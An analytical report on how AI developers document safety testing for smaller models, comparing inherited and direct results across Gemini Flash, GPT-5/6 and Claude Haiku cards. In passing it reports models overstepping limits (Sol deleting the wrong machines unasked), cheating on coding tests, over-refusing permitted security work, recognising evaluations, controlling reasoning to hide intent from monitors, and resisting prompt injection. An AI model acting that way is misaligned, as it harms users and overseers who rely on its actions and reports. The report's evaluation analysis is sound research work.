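The second decision would have been reasonable. The two July cards give nine scores for 3.5 Flash-Lite that can be compared with 3.1 Pro's. It is behind on seven, level on one and ahead only on GDPVal-AA v2. On Terminal-bench 2.1, probably the closest of these benchmarks to hacking, it is almost 20 points behind. Google DeepMind could have argued that the model was weaker, as it had for 3.1 Flash-Lite. Instead it repeated the wording it used for 3.6 Flash, which claims no material gain and includes the remark that the model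 "excels at agents and coding". This makes the missing cybersecurity tests look like more of an omission than they probably were.

### What direct testing of 3.7 Flash found

In August, Google DeepMind tested a Flash model directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives results for each risk domain under the April 2026 version of the company's framework, which includes both CCLs and tracked capability levels (TCLs). 3.7 Flash reached none of these levels, but one result had changed since the 3.1 Pro evaluation in February.

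| Domain | 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 3.7 Flash, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Below alert threshold | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Cybersecurity | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold |
| Machine-learning research | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold |
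| Stealth and situational awareness | Below alert threshold | TCL not reached |

In February, Google DeepMind found that 3.1 Pro could give accurate and actionable CBRN information, but its instructions for critical stages were not complete or detailed enough. In August, some of the experts testing 3.7 Flash got accurate and actionable information for every stage in both scenarios they tried. The company classified the model as below the CCL because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details.

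Google DeepMind may have missed this change in the earlier Flash cards. If 3.6 Flash was already over the CBRN alert threshold in July, it had made a material gain over 3.1 Pro in that domain, and the company was wrong to report none. The two cards are dated only 23 days apart on the company's index.

It is also possible that the model crossed the threshold with the 3.7 update. On LABBench2, a set of biology research tasks, 3.7 Flash scored 82.1% and 3.6 Flash scored 76.1%. On the BioMysteryBench problems that humans can solve, they scored 87.1% and 80.6%. These are sizeable gains for one update, but the card has no figures for 3.1 Pro or 3.5 Flash, so it is unclear how much of the rise came earlier. Google DeepMind may also have changed the test or the threshold, since it used a newer framework in August. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

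Google DeepMind's earlier judgment that 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash were unlikely to reach any CCL holds up better. 3.7 Flash was below the CCLs and beats 3.6 Flash on nearly every benchmark in the August card, so its predecessors were very probably below them too. The safety buffer also worked as intended for CBRN, since capability reached the warning level between two full assessments but did not reach the CCL.

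The August results also suggest a possible explanation for 3.6 Flash's MLE-Bench result. 3.7 Flash could complete individual coding tasks but could not combine them into a complete research project without human help, so it stayed below the alert threshold for machine-learning research. If 3.6 Flash had the same limitation, it could have scored well on MLE-Bench without being any closer to automating research.

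3.7 Flash had better situational awareness than the old flagship, 3.1 Pro, and performed about as well on stealth. It also reached an alert threshold for CBRN that 3.1 Pro had not, so by August 2026 the cheaper model was the more dangerous of the two in that area. 3.7 Flash had an introductory price of $0.75 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and $3.75 per million output tokens, while the July card lists 3.1 Pro at $2 and $12.

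### Less room for error with 3.8 Flash

Google DeepMind went back to relying on an earlier model's results for its next model. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), dated about three weeks after the 3.7 Flash card, reports no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in the framework's domains compared with 3.7 Flash. The company concludes that 3.8 Flash is also unlikely to reach any TCL or CCL.

3.7 Flash is a better reference model for 3.8 Flash than 3.1 Pro was for 3.6 Flash. It is in the same tier, Google DeepMind had tested it only weeks before, and 3.8 Flash builds on it. But it had reached the alert threshold in two domains, CBRN and cybersecurity, which left less distance to the CCL.

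The safety-buffer reasoning in the 3.1 Pro card allows a developer to assume that later models are below a CCL only if the tested model was below the alert threshold. 3.7 Flash met that condition for manipulation and machine-learning research but not for CBRN or cybersecurity. For 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, Google treated an earlier cybersecurity alert as a reason to run more tests. The 3.8 Flash card mentions no additional testing in either domain, although Google describes the model as an advance in software engineering, which is related to cybersecurity.

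Google DeepMind may have based its "assessments" of 3.8 Flash on the same automated tests as before. But its public case was weaker than the one it made for 3.6 Flash, even though the evidence mattered more this time.

Any uncertainty about 3.7 Flash carries over to 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind warns that its manipulation tests may not have revealed everything the model can do. It also found that 3.7 Flash could tell when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave differently during it, and a comparison with 3.8 Flash would not correct for that if both models did the same.

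### Why the content-safety scores don't add up

Google DeepMind tests every Flash model directly for ordinary content safety instead of relying on another model's results. It runs automated tests to see whether answers follow its policies, and specialists outside the development team try to provoke bad answers.

For these tests, the cards give only the difference between each model's score and that of the previous model in the same tier, not the scores themselves. Here are the differences for English text and for the multilingual test, in percentage points. A negative number is an improvement.

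| Model | Compared with | Text safety | Multilingual safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 |

Google DeepMind states in each card that it has improved its evaluations, so the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Because a point on the May test may not equal a point on the September test, the multilingual column's total of −3.13 does not establish that 3.8 Flash is about 3 points safer than 3 Flash in languages other than English.

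Suppose, for example, that 3.5 Flash broke the rules in 8% of answers on the July test and 3.6 Flash in 2.55%, a drop of 5.45 points. Google DeepMind then adds harder questions for August, and 3.6 Flash breaks the rules in 9% of answers on the new test. The model hasn't changed, but its rate has risen by 6.45 points. That rise wouldn't appear in any card, because each card compares two models on the same test, so adding up the published differences would miss it too.

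The missing starting level is just as much of a problem, because without it readers can't check whether Google DeepMind is right to call the change a slight regression. The 5.4-point rise from 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash could be from 1% to 6.4%, more than six times as many bad answers, or from 30% to 35.4%, less than a fifth more.

If the score is the share of answers that break policy, it can't be below zero, so the differences set minimum scores. A model whose score rose by 5.4 points must now score at least 5.4%, and 3.5 Flash must have scored at least 5.45% on the July multilingual test, because 3.6 Flash scored 5.45 points lower. Google DeepMind reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious", so these minimums are not rates of serious harm.

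Small regressions can also go unnoticed when each card compares its model only with the previous one. According to the last three Flash cards, unjustified refusals rose by 0.25, 0.84 and 1.1 points, and Google DeepMind described them as low each time. That may be accurate, but no card gives the current rate or the change since 3.5 Flash.

Customers also can't use these figures to choose between tiers. Google DeepMind reports that 3.5 Flash-Lite improved by 8.14 points on text safety, while 3.6 Flash, from the same month, improved by 1.35. The first figure compares Flash-Lite with 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the second compares Flash with 3.5 Flash. Flash-Lite may have improved more only because its predecessor was worse, and it could still be the less safe of the two. OpenAI's card for its voice models avoids this problem by giving absolute scores for both models.

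Google DeepMind could fix most of this by publishing each model's absolute score and rerunning an older model, such as 3 Flash, whenever it changes the test. In their own tests, the specialists compared every Flash and Flash-Lite model from 3.5 onwards with 3.1 Pro, so those models share one baseline, but the cards give the result only as "no egregious concerns".

### Descriptions that point to older cards

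The Flash cards rely on earlier cards for descriptions as well as test results. To learn how Google DeepMind trained 3.8 Flash, a reader has to go from its card to those for 3.7 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash and finally 3 Pro. The sections on known limitations and safety policies refer back through the same cards. Each Flash card describes its model as "based on" the previous one, which could mean that Google trained the older model further, distilled it or reused its design.

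Pointing to an older card saves repetition but leaves a gap if the training data has since changed, as it has for 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind gives the model a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, so its training data must include material from around that date. For a description of the data, the references lead back to the 3 Pro card. The company's index dates the latest version of that card to 18 November 2025, too early to cover the newer material.

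The 3.8 Flash card also shows signs of copied text. A footnote under its content-safety table describes the tone score as a comparison with 3 Flash, but the column heading names 3.7 Flash. The card also refers to 3.7 Flash under "acceptable usage", where it should name 3.8 Flash. These errors are small, but the first leaves it unclear which model Google DeepMind used as the baseline for the tone score.

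### Gemini 4: one detailed report and several models

Despite these gaps, Google DeepMind identifies in the Flash cards which model it tested and explains why it thinks the result carries over. Even this information was missing for most of the Gemini 4 family in November 2026.

In October, Google published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) along with a blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The report runs to more than ninety pages and covers CBRN, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control. It includes outside testing and attempts to break the model's safeguards, and the CBRN chapter also considers whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. The report contains far more than any of the Flash cards, but it is about Argon.

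Google released three more Gemini 4 models within weeks: Carbon in October, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) calls Hydrogen "our daily driver for agentic workflows". *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google places it below Carbon and Argon, as a fast and cheap model for everyday coding. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Neon as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost.

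Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, had an entry for Argon on 23 November but none for Carbon, Hydrogen or Neon. The company was still maintaining the index and had added or updated an entry for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November. The index also lists cards for minor relatives of the main models, such as audio and image versions of Flash. The Argon entry dates from 13 October, before Hydrogen and Neon came out, so it is unlikely to contain test results for either. The missing cards may just have been late, since Neon had been out for only five days.

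Google has published cards late before. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke its commitments to the US government and at an international summit. Google called that suggestion "inaccurate". The card was six pages long when it appeared, and an expert quoted by Fortune found its safety information "meager". The index gives April 2025 dates for the Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite cards, though these may be revision dates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that the company would publish a detailed technical report once per model family. Publishing one long report for Argon and little for related models would fit that policy.

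The Argon report can't cover the other models without an argument that its results apply to them. For Hydrogen, the obvious argument is that it is weaker than Argon, since Google places it below Argon. This works only in domains where Google DeepMind could rule out that Argon had reached the CCL. In any other domain, Google would have to test Hydrogen or give it Argon's safeguards.

Google could also compare Hydrogen with 3.7 Flash, which it had tested directly and found to be below every CCL. But it would have to show that Hydrogen, a new-generation model, was not materially better at CBRN or cyber tasks than 3.7 Flash, which had already reached the alert thresholds for both.

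Neon is harder to place than Hydrogen because its price is a poor guide to its capability. Neon costs less than Carbon but scored one point higher on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of benchmark scores. A one-point lead may only mean that the two are about equal, but Neon's lower price is not a reason to treat it as the weaker model. Even if Google had published a full set of tests for Carbon, it would need to compare the two models directly in each dangerous domain before applying the results to Neon.

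## One card for a family, and models released without a card: OpenAI

OpenAI usually describes a family's smaller models in the flagship's system card, whereas Google DeepMind writes a short card for each one. A shared card can give full results for every model, or full results for one model and a few figures for the rest. OpenAI has published both kinds since April 2025, when it also released three models without a card.

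### o3 and o4-mini, tested side by side

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, with one system card. OpenAI ran almost every test in the card on both models (OpenAI, 2025). It also gave both models to outside testers, including METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and Pattern Labs, a security company. In the table below, all rows except the last two show scores from 0 to 1.

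| Test | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to difficult harmful requests | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Safe answers under StrongReject jailbreaks | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Follows the system message over the developer's | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Doesn't give away answers when told to act as a tutor | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Made-up answers about people (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges solved | 59% | 41% |
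| Task length completed half the time (METR) | 1 h 30 min | 1 h 15 min |

o3 and o4-mini refuse harmful requests about equally well, but they differ much more when instructions conflict. OpenAI trains its models to put the system message first, then the message from the developer who built the product, then the user's. In a test where students try to trick a tutoring product, they succeeded about 9% of the time with o3 and 31% with o4-mini. A company that built a tutor on o4-mini after seeing only o3's results would have greatly underestimated how often this happens. OpenAI says smaller models are usually worse at following instructions, and it gives a similar reason for the made-up answers, which is that smaller models know less about the world.

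The hacking results are more mixed. o3 solved more of OpenAI's own challenges at every level of difficulty, but Pattern Labs found little difference between the two models, which each solved 23 of its 36 challenges. o3 did better on the easy challenges and o4-mini on the medium ones, and o4-mini had the higher success rate at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (34% against 29%). Whether o4-mini is weaker at hacking therefore depends on which test is used. OpenAI didn't have to settle this, because it had tested both models directly and found both below its High threshold.

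### GPT-4.1: three models and no card

Two days before that card came out, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano to developers without one. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate system card.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that system cards are the industry's main tool for describing a company's safety testing, though he noted that publishing them was voluntary. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a safety report more important.

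OpenAI gave a fuller answer in May, when it brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT users and replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for everyone. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems work, said GPT-4.1 added no new modalities or ways of interacting with the model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. On the same day, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with results for several models, including GPT-4.1. The hub covered harmful content, jailbreaks, made-up answers and conflicting instructions, but it wasn't a system card and didn't assess dangerous capabilities.

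Heidecke's answer is better than the spokesperson's because it names a reference model. "Not a frontier model" doesn't tell readers which tested model GPT-4.1 is supposed to be weaker than. o3's card didn't exist yet when GPT-4.1 came out, but once it did, the weaker-model argument was reasonable for dangerous capabilities. It couldn't establish how well GPT-4.1 mini refuses harmful requests or follows a developer's rules, and o4-mini's results that same week showed how much worse a small model can be at following those rules.

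### Which GPT-5 models OpenAI tested

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 as a set of models. The two full-size models were gpt-5-main, which answered most questions quickly, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasoned first. Each had a mini version, and developers could also use the even smaller gpt-5-thinking-nano. OpenAI says the card focuses on the two full-size models and that an appendix has results for the others. The table below lists the models for which the card gives or discusses results.

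| Test | Full-size models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmful image requests | thinking, main | thinking-mini, main-mini, thinking-nano |
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing too readily) | thinking, main | None |
| Conflicting instructions and prompt injection | thinking, main | None |
| Factual errors in typical ChatGPT conversations | thinking, main | None |
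| Factual errors on public long-answer prompts | thinking | thinking-mini, thinking-nano |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | thinking, main | thinking-mini, thinking-nano |
| Deception | thinking | None |
| Health | thinking, main | thinking-mini |
| Languages and social bias | thinking, main | None |
| Biological capability | thinking | None |
| Refusing help with biological weapons | thinking | thinking-mini |
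| Hacking | thinking | thinking-mini |
| AI self-improvement | thinking | thinking-mini, on one of six tests |
| Testing by outside organisations | thinking | None |

Main-mini has the least coverage, appearing only in the first row. It replaced gpt-5-main when ChatGPT users ran out of messages. OpenAI made a headline claim that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users compared with GPT-4o, but it measured this on gpt-5-main. The measurement therefore didn't cover the model that free users talked to after reaching their limit.

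Outside testing had also narrowed since April. METR, Pattern Labs and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had examined both o3 and o4-mini. In August they reported only on gpt-5-thinking.

For nano, the appendix was still an improvement. OpenAI lists GPT-4.1 nano as its predecessor, and that model had come out without a card.

### Mini against full-size in GPT-5

OpenAI reports lower SimpleQA "hallucination rates" for the smaller models (0.26 for thinking-mini and 0.31 for nano) than for thinking (0.40). For each model, the share of correct answers and the hallucination rate add up to 1 or less, and the remainder is presumably the share of questions the model declined to answer. The smaller models may therefore have lower rates because they declined more often.

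| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong when it did answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

Thinking-mini makes fewer errors overall than the full-size model because it declines to answer about half the questions. When it answers, it is wrong more often than the full-size model. It is still a large improvement on o4-mini, which answered about as many questions correctly but hardly ever declined. No one could have predicted these results from the full-size model, because OpenAI had changed how readily the smaller one declines to answer.

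The smaller model was slightly safer in tests on biological weapons. OpenAI used prompts from biologists who had tried to get dangerous help from earlier models. Thinking-mini responded safely to 93.6% of these prompts and thinking to 92.1%. On a second set of prompts, which resembled real traffic, the scores were 96.8% and 95.7%. These tests measure only the effect of the models' training, not of the filters around them.

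The hacking results are the clearest case of a small model outdoing its flagship at something dangerous. In OpenAI's Cyber Range tests, a model has to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. OpenAI ran each of the five scenarios 30 times. Without help, gpt-5-thinking solved none of them, while thinking-mini solved one scenario in two of its 30 attempts. That difference could easily be luck, but the gap was wider when OpenAI gave the models a rough plan. Thinking-mini then solved the first scenario consistently and two others occasionally. It also became the first OpenAI model to solve the hardest kind, an attack on an online shop.

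OpenAI thinks the likely reason is that thinking-mini worked longer than thinking did. If so, the difference comes from the time spent on each attempt rather than from knowledge, and comparing general benchmark scores wouldn't have revealed it. The two models did about equally well on a separate set of hacking puzzles.

OpenAI judged the whole GPT-5 series to be below its High threshold for cybersecurity. It would have reached the same verdict if it had tested only gpt-5-thinking and assumed that the mini model was weaker. That assumption would have been wrong, and it could have led to a wrong verdict if the models had been closer to the threshold.

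### OpenAI's small models since 2025

OpenAI spreads its documentation of newer small models across launch posts, shared cards, appendices and addenda. The launch post *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* gives about fifteen capability benchmarks for each model but no safety scores, and refers readers to a system card addendum for the safeguards. OpenAI covers GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna in one card.

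OpenAI covered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the appendix to the card for its flagship, Astra. It has since added two October updates on Luna, one of which also covers Sol, to its index of safety documents. It has also added an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, which is named after the cheaper model in the GPT-5.6 family.

| Small model | Document | Tests reported for the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Shared card with o3 | Almost all, including outside tests |
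| GPT-4.1 mini and nano | No system card | None at launch |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | GPT-5 card | Content safety, facts, health, hacking, refusals on biology |
| gpt-5-main-mini | Appendix to the GPT-5 card | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, images |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-5 card and appendix | The same as main-mini, plus facts |
| GPT-5.4 mini and nano | Launch post and a system card addendum | Capability benchmarks in the post; safeguards in the addendum |
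| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | Shared card with Sol | Content safety, health, and biology and hacking tests for the High threshold |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | Shared update card with Sol | Behaviour and capability |
| GPT-6 Luna | Appendix to the Astra card, then two October updates | A section on Luna and Sol, and later a Luna addendum |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to the Astra card | An addendum of its own |

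Since GPT-4.1, OpenAI has included every small model in this table in a safety document. For the GPT-6 models, though, the titles and the change log show only where the models are covered, not how many new tests OpenAI ran or how many conclusions it took from Astra.

The right document can be hard to find. The addendum of 29 October is titled an update to the "GPT-6 Luna System Card", but according to the change log, the original material on Luna is in an appendix to Astra's card. The August update to GPT-5.6 also left two models called Luna in use at once, which OpenAI distinguishes by month. The August version runs in ChatGPT, while the July version still runs in ChatGPT Work and in OpenAI's coding product, Codex.

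The launch post for GPT-5.4 mini shows why capability benchmarks are a poor substitute for safety results. Mini scored about 3 points below the full model on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test (54.4% against 57.7%), and 15 points below it on command-line work. On a test of finding details in very long documents, mini scored 33.6% and the full model 79.3%. Mini could look nearly as capable as GPT-5.4 or much weaker, depending on the benchmark, and none of the benchmarks in the post measures how it handles a harmful request.

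### Own results and inherited results in the GPT-5.6 card

The GPT-5.6 card is closer to the o3 card than to the GPT-5 card. It has separate columns for Sol, Terra and Luna in its tables on harmful requests, images, prompt injection, health, mental health, and asking permission before risky actions on a computer.

The smaller models, Terra and Luna, scored higher than the flagship, Sol, on several safety tests, so judging them by Sol's scores would have underestimated them there. On OpenAI's eight sets of difficult harmful requests, Terra scored higher than Sol on seven and Luna scored higher than Sol on six. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, Sol gave policy-compliant answers 85.6% of the time, Luna 90.5% and Terra 94.7%.

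Gore was the main exception, with scores of 0.708 for Sol, 0.600 for Terra and 0.585 for Luna. Every gore score in that table is a multiple of 1/65, which suggests a set of 65 prompts. If so, Luna failed eight more prompts than Sol, which could be chance. Most of the gaps in the other direction are small too, so the safest reading is that the three models are about equal on content and that size does not predict which is better.

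Size mattered more in practical work. When OpenAI's overwriting test also required the model to finish the task correctly, Sol succeeded 44% of the time, Terra 37% and Luna 32%.

For several other tests, OpenAI reports results for Sol only. One of these is deployment simulation, in which the company takes real past conversations, has the new model write the last reply and counts the bad ones. It used a similar method on coding work inside the company and found that Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 had, though still rarely. In one case, Sol couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete. Without asking, it picked three others, killed the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. OpenAI says it is still expanding the use of deployment simulation and limited it to Sol for this card. The card therefore doesn't show whether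 Terra and Luna also take such actions more often than GPT-5.5.

Terra may not, because it differed from Sol on at least one other worrying trait. OpenAI tested whether models can control their written reasoning on request, since a model that can do this might also hide bad intentions from a monitor. On reasoning of about 5,000 tokens, Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Terra's rate was about as low as that of earlier models. OpenAI didn't run the test on Luna.

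The most important inherited result is OpenAI's finding that Sol is below the Critical threshold for hacking, the level above High. To test this, OpenAI had Sol work for days on widely used, well-defended software such as web browsers. Sol found promising flaws and in some cases gained partial control, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI applied this result to Terra and Luna because they are smaller than Sol and did worse on related tests, such as OpenAI's internal hacking challenges.

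This is a good form of the weaker-model argument, because OpenAI compared the models in the dangerous domain itself. Sol solved 96.7% of the hacking challenges, Terra came between Sol and GPT-5.5, and Luna came between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI also compared the family on three other tests of finding or exploiting software flaws. It spells out the ranking for one of them, where Sol leads, followed by Terra and then Luna. A smaller model could still have some unusual strength, as thinking-mini had on the Cyber Range, that shows over several days of work but that shorter tests miss.

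The argument about biology is less complete. OpenAI concludes that none of the three models needs to be treated as Critical, but it reports results from the three tests behind this conclusion only for Sol, and it doesn't explain why those results also apply to Terra and Luna.

| Test for the Critical threshold | Sol's score | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which variants of a gene-therapy virus will assemble | 0.529 | 0.600 |
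| Picking out the protein variant that binds | 7.6% | 30% |
| Designing DNA that beats a free design tool | 13.7% | 90% |

The assumption that Terra and Luna are weaker is plausible, since Sol outscored both on three of the four easier biology tests. Terra scored highest on the fourth, a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge. But OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers on that test to avoid understating ability, and it suspects the test is now too easy to separate strong models.

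Newer and more capable models don't always score higher on the Critical tests either. GPT-5.4 Thinking got 3.5% on the protein test, while its successor GPT-5.5 got 0.4%. On the protein and DNA tests, a smaller sibling could score several times higher than Sol and still be below the warning level. The margin is much smaller on the virus test, where a separate score for Terra would have been most useful.

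### When the largest model is High

Once OpenAI classifies a flagship as High, it can no longer clear the other models in its family on the grounds that they are weaker than the flagship. It has to test each one or extend the flagship's safeguards to all of them, and it has done some of both.

With GPT-5, OpenAI mostly extended the larger model's safeguards to gpt-5-thinking-mini. It treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology as a precaution, because the model was close to the threshold. It ran the same two-stage filter on all traffic to both models. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model checked those for dangerous content. The rules for banning users also applied to both models.

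OpenAI tested these protections much more thoroughly on the larger model. Nineteen biologists spent about 380 hours trying to break gpt-5-thinking's safeguards and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three of these contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for weapons, and its filter would have blocked all three. The company reports no such exercise for thinking-mini. It also didn't retest the filter for either model, and relied on results from ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that used the same filter. Reusing those results is easier to justify than reusing another model's refusal rate, because the filter hadn't changed.

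OpenAI doesn't mention nano in its description of these safeguards, although developers could buy access to it. The company may have considered it too weak to matter. Nano answered only 11% of SimpleQA questions correctly, far fewer than the other models in its family, but SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions rather than a biology test, and OpenAI doesn't discuss a biology result for nano.

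In 2026, OpenAI's small models reached its High threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in cybersecurity, and it describes the GPT-5.6 family as the first in which smaller and faster members were rated High in any category. GPT-5.4 mini and nano therefore can't have been rated High. Four months later, Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, beat GPT-5.4 on the internal hacking challenges, so OpenAI could hardly have rated it lower than the older flagship.

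That "first" is correct only if GPT-5.5 Instant doesn't count as a smaller member of the GPT-5.5 family, and OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models. According to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, OpenAI was already treating that fast model as High in cybersecurity and biology.

OpenAI tested all three GPT-5.6 models against the High threshold, then tailored the safeguards to each. Tailoring avoids giving the cheapest model protections designed for the strongest, but it requires more evidence, because OpenAI has to show that each model's safeguards are sufficient.

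The smaller models' safeguards also matter because OpenAI lets users retry a prompt on a less capable model when Sol's cybersecurity filters block it. Those filters are strict enough to block some legitimate work, so the option helps honest users, but it also gives attackers a second attempt against a different set of defences. Safety then depends on how limited the weaker model is and how well its own filters work.

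GPT-6 raises the same problem at the Critical threshold. OpenAI found that Astra meets this threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI therefore can't use Astra's result to clear GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna the way it used GPT-5.6 Sol's result to clear Terra and Luna. It would need to test them directly or compare them with an older model it had cleared, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

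Giving them all of Astra's protections would be more cautious, but expensive. OpenAI monitors every use of Astra with tools for signs that the model is acting against its instructions, at what the company calls "significant compute cost". That cost is easier to afford for a flagship than for Luna, which people choose, or get by default, because it is cheap to run.

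## Small models tested and documented separately: Claude Haiku and Grok Fast

In April 2025, OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". Six months later, Anthropic used the same words about Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest and fastest model, but published 39 pages of test results for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 treats the model's limited capability as a reason to shorten some of the testing rather than skip it. xAI also published a separate card for Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper relative of Grok 4, in September 2025.

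### Which tests Anthropic ran on Haiku 4.5

Anthropic's two previous releases were Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both larger than Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5, published a month before Haiku's, includes a detailed alignment assessment, which looks for signs that a model deceives people, resists oversight or otherwise acts on goals its developer didn't intend. Haiku 4.5 got the same content safety and agent safety tests as Sonnet 4.5, but less testing in most other areas.

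| Area | Run on Haiku 4.5 | Left out or shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Content safety | Single requests, long conversations, child safety, bias | – |
| Agent safety | Malicious coding requests, prompt injection | Tests of injection filters outside computer use |
| Alignment | Automated audit, review of behaviour during training, one sabotage test | Examination of the model's internal workings, other sabotage tests |
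| Model welfare | Eight traits and a test of task preferences | Full assessment |
| Biology and autonomy | Automated tests | Trials with human participants, expert red-teaming |
| Cybersecurity | Some of the usual tests | The rest |
| Outside testing | A prompt-injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, a security company | Pre-release tests by government partners |

Anthropic also ran three scenarios designed to lead Haiku 4.5 into blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. It withheld the full scores because the model often wrote that the scenarios looked like tests. Haiku 4.5 behaved almost perfectly, but Anthropic didn't consider this reliable evidence of how it would act in a real case.

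### Haiku 4.5 beside Sonnet 4.5

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Malicious coding requests refused | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Sensitive but permitted coding requests completed | 88.9% | 97.5% |
| Prompt injections resisted in computer use, without filters | 72.2% | 78.0% |
| Prompt injections resisted in computer use, with filters | 92.4% | 82.6% |
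| Prompt injections resisted in tool use, without filters | 93.4% | 96.0% |
| Cheating on coding tasks that invite it (lower is better) | 6% | 1% |
| Cheating on impossible tasks (lower is better) | 30% | 53% |
| Cheating on impossible tasks after an instruction not to (lower is better) | 23% | 20% |

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 perform about equally on harmful requests, and the gap on malicious coding requests is little more than one prompt in a set of 49. Haiku was clearly worse at helping with permitted security work, such as analysing the results of a penetration test. Anthropic then revised the instructions it gives the models in its coding product. With the new instructions, Haiku refused 99.2% of malicious requests and Sonnet refused 95.5%, but Haiku completed only 87.7% of the permitted ones while Sonnet completed them all. Some of Haiku's advantage on refusals may therefore come from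 refusing too much.

In computer use, Haiku 4.5 was easier to hijack than Sonnet 4.5 when neither had filters, but harder to hijack when both did. A company that knew only how well the filters worked for Sonnet would have underestimated how well they worked for Haiku.

The results on cheating are mixed as well. Haiku 4.5 was more likely to write code that handled only the visible test cases, but less likely to fake a solution to an impossible task. Telling the models not to cheat reduced Sonnet's rate by 33 points and Haiku's by only 7. This is consistent with OpenAI's remark that smaller models are usually worse at following instructions, although Haiku also started from a lower rate.

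Anthropic found another difference that depends on the mode. It asked both models to argue opposing sides of political issues and counted pairs of answers that differed substantially in length, tone or willingness to engage. In standard mode, 5.3% of pairs differed this way for each model. Across standard mode and extended thinking, in which a model reasons before answering, the rate was 10% for Haiku and 3.3% for Sonnet. If Anthropic weighted the two modes equally, the rates with extended thinking alone were nearly 15% for Haiku and about 1% for Sonnet.

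### An alignment conclusion that depends on Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor in the alignment audit, where it could set up situations, invent tool results and retry conversations. Sonnet 4.5 also graded the 830 transcripts. Haiku 4.5 scored slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 on overall misaligned behaviour. In its launch post, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, Anthropic called Haiku "by this metric, our safest model yet" and described the difference as statistically significant.

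Anthropic was more cautious in the system card. Haiku 4.5 showed clear signs of suspecting a test in about 9% of transcripts, more than three times the rate for Opus 4.1. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, so Anthropic didn't trust fine comparisons enough to rank Haiku above Sonnet.

The company still thought it "very unlikely" that this awareness was hiding urgent problems, because an examination of Sonnet 4.5's internal workings had been encouraging, Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well since its release, and Haiku 4.5 was somewhat less capable. The first two reasons are evidence about Sonnet 4.5, so the conclusion about Haiku 4.5 is based partly on another model, even though the card relies mostly on direct tests.

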